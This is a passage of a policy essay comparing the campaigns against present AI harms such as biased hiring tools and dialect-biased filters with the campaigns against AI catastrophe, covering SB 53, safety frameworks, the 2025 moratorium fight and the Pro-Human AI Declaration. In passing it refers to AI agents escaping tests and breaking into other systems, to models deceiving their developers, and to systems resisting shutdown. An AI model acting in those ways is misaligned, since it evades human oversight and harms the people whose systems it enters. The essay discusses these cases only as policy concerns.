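An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have created part of that system by requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis. Some of the auditors might eventually have worked on hiring software too, though the SB 53 audits would have covered only frontier developers' compliance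 with their own safety plans.

The two concerns needed different whistleblower laws. California already protected employees who report illegal conduct, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and this covers an engineer who reports unlawful discrimination. But a company can create a catastrophic danger without breaking any law, so SB 53 added protection for certain employees of frontier developers who warn of one. The added protection does not help an engineer worried about a lawful but harmful hiring program.

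Liability also works differently for the two kinds of harm. An applicant who finds out about the bias can sue for lost wages, and the employer can probably pay. A developer whose model caused $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt before paying for all of it, and after an extinction no lawsuit would be possible. The Delphi study suggests compulsory insurance as well as liability, which would help with large accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

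Some measures also work only within a country's borders. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, distinguishes the risks of systems already in use from longer-term risks that arise as AI becomes more capable. A government can address much of the present risk through its own laws, but the longer-term risks require international coordination and influence over the countries where companies build frontier models. For example, Kenya could require employers to audit their hiring software, but it would struggle to audit an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

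### Learning from small failures

Even when two harms need different experts, dealing with one may prepare a regulator for the other. The European Commission's draft describes incident reports as an "early warning system" that reveals harmful patterns. It also requires companies to tell the authorities before changing a faulty system in a way that could hide the cause, for instance by altering log files. An official who has learned to secure the records of a biased credit program would know what records to ask for after an AI agent escaped.

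Most governments have had little practice with incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There is plenty of room to improve, but the benefit is still mostly a prediction.

The lessons may not reach the right people either. In Europe, reports about hiring software go to national authorities, while reports about the riskiest general-purpose models go to the Commission's AI Office. In California, reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no special role in employment discrimination. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will see only an anonymized yearly summary.

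SB 53 is also poorly suited to learning from near misses. Most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve actual harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer might therefore not have to report it, even though a regulator could learn from such a small failure.

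People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Before the *Challenger* disaster, shuttles had come back from several flights with damaged seals, and NASA's managers were reassured by their safe return. A regulator who has dealt with a hundred minor AI incidents might likewise expect later ones to be minor too. And if the worst danger is a decisive catastrophe, regulators may have no smaller version to practise on, though the agents that escaped in 2026 suggest that at least some warning is possible.

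### Where the remedies conflict

One of the sharpest conflicts is over open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download, run and change it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses the arguments of people who disagree about AI risk, sets out the case against releasing advanced systems this way too soon. Such systems are hard to control and need time to align with human aims, so an early release could cause catastrophic harm. Terrorists could also use them, and a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

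Open weights let people who study present harm test a model without asking the company's permission. Silva and Oduro used open-weight models for their count of research papers, so other researchers can repeat it even without ties to the developers. Open weights also help smaller companies compete with the largest ones.

People who favour restrictions reply that a developer could give approved researchers access to a model without publishing it, and that limiting the few most dangerous models would leave thousands of others open. That answers most of the worry about scrutiny, provided that someone other than the developer approves the researchers, but less of the worry about competition. Not all campaigners against present harm favour openness, since people can use downloaded image models to make sexual deepfakes and no company can stop them.

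Restrictions may also improve safety less than their supporters hope. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open biological AI tools are already circulating and that meaningful limits on them would hamper useful research. Researchers have used such tools to design a significantly modified virus. Safeguards on frontier models can't undo the release of these tools, although they could still keep more capable ones from spreading.

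Licensing raises a similar problem. If developers need the government's permission to build the most capable models, the government can stop a dangerous one. But if a licence cost $50 million, it would take 10% of a year's revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.05% from one with revenue of $100 billion. This would give the largest companies an advantage, and both camps worry about the concentration of power. Central control could also help a repressive government keep the best AI for itself.

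Kasirzadeh proposes different kinds of oversight for different risks. A central body would monitor the most advanced development, much as international agencies monitor nuclear material, while a network of regulators would track AI's effects in areas such as finance and health and share their findings. Lawmakers can also spare small companies. SB 53, though not a licensing law, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Both approaches are sensible ways to reduce the conflict, but they can't remove it, because whoever controls the central body still decides who may build the most powerful systems.

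### What companies promise to watch for

AI companies' safety frameworks are an example of measures built around one of the two concerns. They describe the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) adds that companies have sometimes applied them inconsistently.

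A typical framework requires the company to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show, for example, that it could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. As Silva and Oduro found, most frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination, so a model could work much worse for Black users, or put them at a disadvantage in housing, jobs or criminal cases, without the framework requiring the company to act. Some frameworks barely list the risks they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the South Korean company NAVER 10% for how well it reports its risks, because its framework mentions them only as "loss of control" and "misuse".

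The two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, are only partial. NVIDIA's framework includes an ethics committee review, which provides some scrutiny but is weaker than a rule that stops a release.

Defenders of the narrower frameworks can argue that these frameworks fill a gap. Laws against discrimination are decades old, while few laws deal with a model that helps to make weapons. Discrimination is hard to define as a trigger, because a model that works fairly as a tutor may be unfair at screening tenants, and its developer can't foresee every use. A company may also have a separate team that works on bias.

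The first of these replies is weaker than it looks where governments have been cutting back their rules on discrimination. The second is a reason to test for bias in the most common uses, such as hiring, not to omit bias testing. The European Union counts risks to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that a general-purpose model can carry, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The narrow scope of most frameworks is therefore a choice, and it matters more now that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that need only cover catastrophic risk.

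### Filters that misread a dialect

Safety measures can also cause present harm directly. Many chatbots and social media sites block abusive or dangerous text with filters, which learn from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. If those people misunderstand African American English, or if the examples include too little ordinary conversation in it, the filter can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse.

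Silva and Oduro cite research presented at several conferences between 2020 and 2025 that found this kind of harm. Some studies examined filters for hate speech and toxic language, and others examined training that teaches a model to avoid such language or to follow human preferences. Speakers of African American English were especially likely to be harmed.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard American English and 6% in African American English. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week would lose one in the first case and three in the second. If the company makes the filter stricter after a frightening incident, both numbers will probably rise, and the increase may be larger for the speaker of African American English.

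This is the best-documented conflict, but it is only partly between the two campaigns. Hate speech is itself a present harm, so many of these filters protect people from one present harm by inflicting another. A filter against biological weapons screens for quite different content and might not have the same fault, but it would still need testing because people can ask about a disease in any dialect.

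Defenders of filters reply that the fault is in how they are built, and that developers can fix it by collecting better examples and measuring errors separately for each dialect. That seems right, and the fix would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But someone on the safety team has to know about the problem. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro found, only three describe racial harm even partly in the language of safety, so an engineer who searched only for work on "AI safety" could easily miss the rest.

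## What happens when the two camps campaign together?

A civil rights lawyer and a researcher who fears extinction can both want independent audits of AI companies, even if each thinks the other worries about the wrong danger. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps cooperate on selected policies despite such disagreements. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Its drafters came from rival religious and political traditions but agreed on a list of rights without settling where rights come from.

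### Agreeing on what but not on why

Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared problem needs urgent action. The dispute over extinction has gone on for more than a decade, so it probably won't end soon. The urgency is more debatable, as Stix and Maas concede, because someone who thinks AI policy can wait has no reason to cut the argument short.

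They suggest cooperation on norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities watch people or steer their behaviour. Privacy campaigners oppose such tools because they harm people now, and people who worry about the distant future oppose them because a government could use them to impose its values for ever, so both could support the same restrictions.

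Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence on governments when they are united. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA experiments. From the 1950s a community of natural and social scientists opposed missile defence with a consistent message, which helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting it. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have missed a chance to influence policy. Three selected examples can't show that unity caused the successes, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race. The biologists also shared a profession, unlike the two AI camps.

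Allies who agree on a policy without discussing their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose both camps win a law that requires testing before release, and a new model then passes its tests for weapons knowledge but treats Black loan applicants worse than white ones. One camp would expect regulators to block the model, while the other might want them to save that power for graver dangers. A quick deal can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is agreement on a principle so vague that nobody has to do anything. They advise allies to stick to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

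Some of the campaigners who blame both kinds of harm on a few unaccountable AI companies want a much broader alliance to slow or stop the riskiest research by fighting the companies through the courts, competition law, protest and the press. They cite solar geoengineering, which they say much smaller coalitions have delayed for at least a decade. They also expected the urgency of extinction risk to stir the public, but the later message tests contradict this.

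Having a shared opponent helps allies stop something more than it helps them write a law. Breaking up the largest AI companies, licensing frontier models and banning biased hiring software would all limit corporate power, but each would need a quite different bill.

### The fight over state laws in 2025

Researchers in the two fields rarely engage with each other in print, but advocacy groups have cooperated more readily. Their biggest joint effort began in May 2025, when House Republicans put the ten-year ban on state AI laws into their budget bill.

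Opponents wrote several letters to Congress, each with its own reasons. The table draws on Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025), Common Sense Media (2025) and Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

| Letter | Leaders | Signers | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group | More than 140 groups | Rents, civil rights, children's privacy, cyberattacks, biological weapons |
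| 21 May | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance | 77 groups | Children, AI companions, whistleblowers |
| June | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | More than 50 groups | Civil rights, including harm from algorithms |

Demand Progress came closest to a joint platform by mentioning rent-setting software and biological weapons in the same sentence of its letter. EPIC (2025) quotes another passage, which pairs discrimination with "unpredictable safety risks". Encode, a youth-led group that works on both concerns, helped to organise a letter from state lawmakers. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Mothers Against Media Addiction and Americans for Responsible Innovation among its partners. The Senate Commerce Committee's website carried a list of objections titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year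 AI Moratorium*, which could describe an incompletely theorized agreement. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, had tied the ban to federal money for broadband so that it would count as a budget measure. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. The groups warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme, not only of the $500 million meant for AI.

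Cruz then made a deal that could have split the opposition. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some general laws. In the text Reason quotes, the examples include laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The examples don't include laws on discrimination or catastrophe. A state law written specifically about AI discrimination, like Colorado's, would probably have lost its force.

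Child-safety groups could have accepted the deal, but they stayed with the coalition, which attacked the exemption as a loophole that would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. Blackburn backed out. Loyalty may have had little to do with the groups' decision, because the exemption was weak and a better one might have split the coalition.

The Senate's final vote of 99 to 1 makes the victory look easier than it was. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson as saying that party leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the Republicans after the deal collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so removing the ban required four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. One reporter had counted three likely Republican votes that night.

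Hardly anyone in the fight over the ban mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz, who fears it, writes that the Republicans who mattered talked about big technology companies, privacy, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) names Steve Bannon and Mike Davis among the influential populists who opposed the ban. Both belong to a part of Trump's base that distrusts the AI companies he has sided with. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes this split.

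The catastrophe camp therefore gained from a fight that was won with other people's arguments. If the ban had passed, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53, its law on frontier models. Campaigning on present harm thus helped rules on catastrophe, a direction of spillover that the distraction debate usually ignores.

A joint campaign can also distract from a partner's other goals, even when it wins. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, and Axios suggested that the fight over the ban would make it harder to return to that bill.

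The alliance continued after the vote. When Republicans tried to put a similar ban into a defence bill that November, more than 250 groups objected, reusing the sentence about rents and biological weapons, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace USA and the American Association of People with Disabilities were among the signers of a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published in May. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* describes a joint drive with Demand Progress and Public Citizen that collected over 25,000 petitions, including more than 3,000 from the districts of the three Democrats who lead the party's House AI commission.

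### Thirty-three principles

With the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the allies tried to agree on what they wanted as well as what they opposed. The Future of Life Institute coordinated the project, and the groups wrote the text in workshops before ratifying it in New Orleans. The institute announced the declaration on 4 March 2026.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!. The signers include Bannon, Susan Rice, who was a national security adviser to President Obama, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Meredith Whittaker, who had objected that warnings of extinction treat earlier threats to less privileged people as if they did not matter, also signed. So did Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, a foundation in the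 Humanity AI coalition.

More than 40 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The declaration's website now lists 313 organisations and 908 people as signatories.

The catastrophe camp got its main demand, the conditional prohibition from the institute's earlier statement on superintelligence. It also got off-switches and a rule against systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. Parents' groups got a rule against chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment and compulsory tests for whether a chatbot makes users more suicidal.

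Labour got less from the principles, which call for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but don't mention unions. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the text and published eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and protection for workers' civil rights.

No principle mentions discrimination, surveillance or the police. Robert Dillon could cite the principles on privacy, on finding out why a system caused harm, and on holding the people who use it legally responsible, but nothing in the text clearly opposes police use of face recognition. A plausible reason is that stronger language on discrimination would have driven away conservatives such as Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck while the Trump administration was treating work against discrimination as partisan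 ideology. None of the supporters Hardin names is primarily a civil rights organisation, though the full list is much longer. In 2025 the NAACP and Color Of Change had joined the fight over state laws through a separate letter, in which they could give their own reasons.

Some of the principles are also as vague as Stix and Maas feared. Hardly any company would object to AI that is "transparent, accountable, reliable". Criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm are specific enough to put into a bill, but they are far more likely to divide the signers once someone drafts it.

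In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. These questions are easy to agree with, since few people want children to be manipulated. The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) notes that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's efforts as doomerism that helps China.

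A declaration doesn't change the law, so its value depends on whether the signers later back the same bills. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute and the teachers' union both signed a letter on state laws. This is a modest sign that they will, though the letter was also part of a campaign to stop something.

### Votes on data centres

Local campaigns against data centres won most of the related ballot measures in November 2026, a better record than either camp has had in legislatures. It is unclear whether catastrophe groups took part.

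The known links are indirect. Environmental groups have signed letters about state AI laws with catastrophe groups. The Climate Emergency Fund supports groups that organise around data centres, and it also funds the Social Change Lab, which runs message tests that catastrophe campaigners cite. Neither link is evidence that a catastrophe group has helped residents win a vote.

The residents may not have needed the help, since a voter can oppose a data centre over household bills or the local environment without having any view on superintelligence. A campaigner who brought up extinction at a planning meeting could even make the residents' objections easier to dismiss.

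The two groups also want different things from the same vote. People who fear catastrophe welcome obstacles to the computing power that frontier models need, but residents get what they want as soon as the company builds somewhere else. Suppose a developer plans ten data centres, loses two local votes and moves both buildings to other states. Residents of both towns have won, and frontier development has been somewhat delayed and made more expensive. If towns everywhere refused, the effect could be large, but residents of one town have little reason to campaign in the next.

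### The companies' warnings as evidence

Also in November, Public Citizen and other groups sued AI companies under consumer protection law, citing warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could cause a catastrophe. This approach combines the two concerns without requiring the two camps to agree. The groups can quote the people who build the systems instead of predicting extinction themselves, and a company that wants to dismiss the danger may have to contradict its chief executive.

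Public Citizen's agenda has broadened. After the 2025 vote, it asked Congress for a national minimum standard to protect consumers, workers and creators in its statement *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. In March 2026 it endorsed the declaration that would prohibit superintelligence, and that summer it joined the call for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in can't explain the endorsement, which came four months earlier. Contact with catastrophe groups may have influenced Public Citizen, but it has opposed powerful companies for decades and could have reached the same position alone.

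The suit is weeks old, so nobody knows whether a court will accept the argument. The approach could also hurt the catastrophe camp, because executives may stop giving warnings if lawyers can quote them in court. Campaigners would then lose some of the best-known people who support their case.

### What allies give up

Money is one source of distrust. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research and OpenAI's grants for work on controlling superhuman systems. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harm algorithms do now, also objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance. A group that considers this narrative harmful can't easily sign a statement that repeats it.

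Groups that campaign together also attract each other's critics. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, critics accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups spread much of this accusation, but grants that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise the risks. A small civil liberties group that signs a letter with one of these groups may face questions about its ally's donors.

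In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the charge that companies invented the warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't address AlgorithmWatch's complaint about priorities.

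Cooperation can also make people less candid. Some people who fear catastrophe worry that they will stop making arguments they believe because allies in AI ethics would find those arguments strange. Others reply that allies bring knowledge as well as pressure. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the allies have to say together. Two groups can sign a joint letter about state laws and still disagree in public about everything else, unless they also share a name and a spokesperson.

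Mowshowitz draws a related distinction from the 2025 vote between opposing a terrible bill and trying to pass a good one. Opponents can honestly list every reason to reject the bill, including reasons that matter more to other people, but supporters have to say what the bill is really for. One reader replied that the vote seemed to support the opposite lesson, that supporters should add something for everyone and build a giant coalition. This approach might win more votes, but it also produces a bill with many parts, which negotiators can remove one at a time.

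The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 put the alliance to the hardest kind of test, an offer to one partner. It mainly threatened state laws on frontier models, so campaigners against present harm could have decided that most of what they cared about was safe. Demand Progress still organised a letter against the draft, arguing that states were the only governments protecting people from AI. As in 2025, the group also had selfish reasons to refuse, since nobody could be sure how well the draft's exceptions would hold up in court.

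### A broad movement or a narrow one

For years, people who feared catastrophe mostly avoided alliances and spoke directly to officials. That brought results, including parts of Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which suggests that gains made without public support are easy to reverse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement and accepts that building one may require safety advocates to give up some control of their story.

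Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that AI thinkers in the San Francisco area have gone from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan in which the more careful companies race to build dangerous AI before anyone else, then use their lead to make it safe. A union or a church has no role in that plan except to trust the companies, so people who adopt it have little to offer an ally.

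Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes to make alliances easier by treating AI safety as ordinary safety engineering. Lawmakers could then target failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. This would suit experts in software security and ethics, but it would work less well for people who fear extinction, because they expect few observable failures before the worst one.

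Some sceptics of extinction warnings also favour a broad effort and agree that governments neglect catastrophes. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, or at most about $16 billion a year worldwide. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness, most of which governments never carried out. Insurers say losses from a major cyberattack could far exceed what their market can absorb.

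These sceptics think AI makes existing dangers worse, so they believe governments should strengthen hospitals, computer networks and other defences, which would help whether or not superintelligence is near. They think most warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and that these warnings hurt safety efforts by drawing attention away from dangers with better evidence.

The best reply to the sceptics uses their own example, pandemics. Governments ignored sober, well-supported warnings that had been available for a decade, so dropping the alarming story might mean that nobody listens. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that September as in the whole previous year. Even after that rise, AI ranked only 22nd of Shor's 39 issues. Nate Soares went to Washington to meet one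 member of Congress, and by his account about six others came in with urgent questions.

According to Soares, the members of Congress asked how much time was left and what to do. That is evidence that talk of extinction gets a hearing. Sceptics don't deny this, but they doubt whether it leads to better policy. To make use of that moment, a campaigner would have needed more than a prediction: a practical proposal, such as stronger cybersecurity or independent audits.

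The two sides may be closer on policy than the argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, brought together people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and people who expect slower change. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself, that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. The list is concrete enough to satisfy Stix and Maas, but it comes from a dispute about how fast AI will advance, and discrimination is not among its main points.

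### How much the alliances added

Joint campaigns appear to have done better than separate ones. Groups focused on catastrophe saw SB 1047 vetoed, and campaigners against discrimination lost AB 2930 and then Colorado's law. Together, the two camps helped stop the ban on state AI laws.

The comparison is very weak. Opponents of the ban had to win over four Republican senators, while supporters of a state bill need majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature. Groups also choose which fights to join. A ban on nearly all state AI laws threatened every group and was unpopular with governors of both parties, so it might have failed even if the two camps had not worked together. And in Mowshowitz's account of the decisive arguments, the catastrophe camp has little visible role beyond the organising that groups such as Encode did.

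The other campaigns provide little evidence. The data-centre votes suggest that a campaign on present harm can win without obvious help from the catastrophe camp, but the votes took place two months after Coxon's warning, when many voters had just heard that AI might kill them. There is no similar text by one camp alone to compare with the declaration, and the lawsuit has no result.

State legislatures could provide better evidence, because many of them consider similar AI bills in the same year. Researchers could compare bills backed by one camp with bills backed by both, although more popular bills would still attract more allies. Campaigners could avoid that problem with an experiment, randomly assigning legislators to receive a letter from a civil rights group, a group concerned with AI catastrophe, or both, and counting how many agreed to sponsor the bill.
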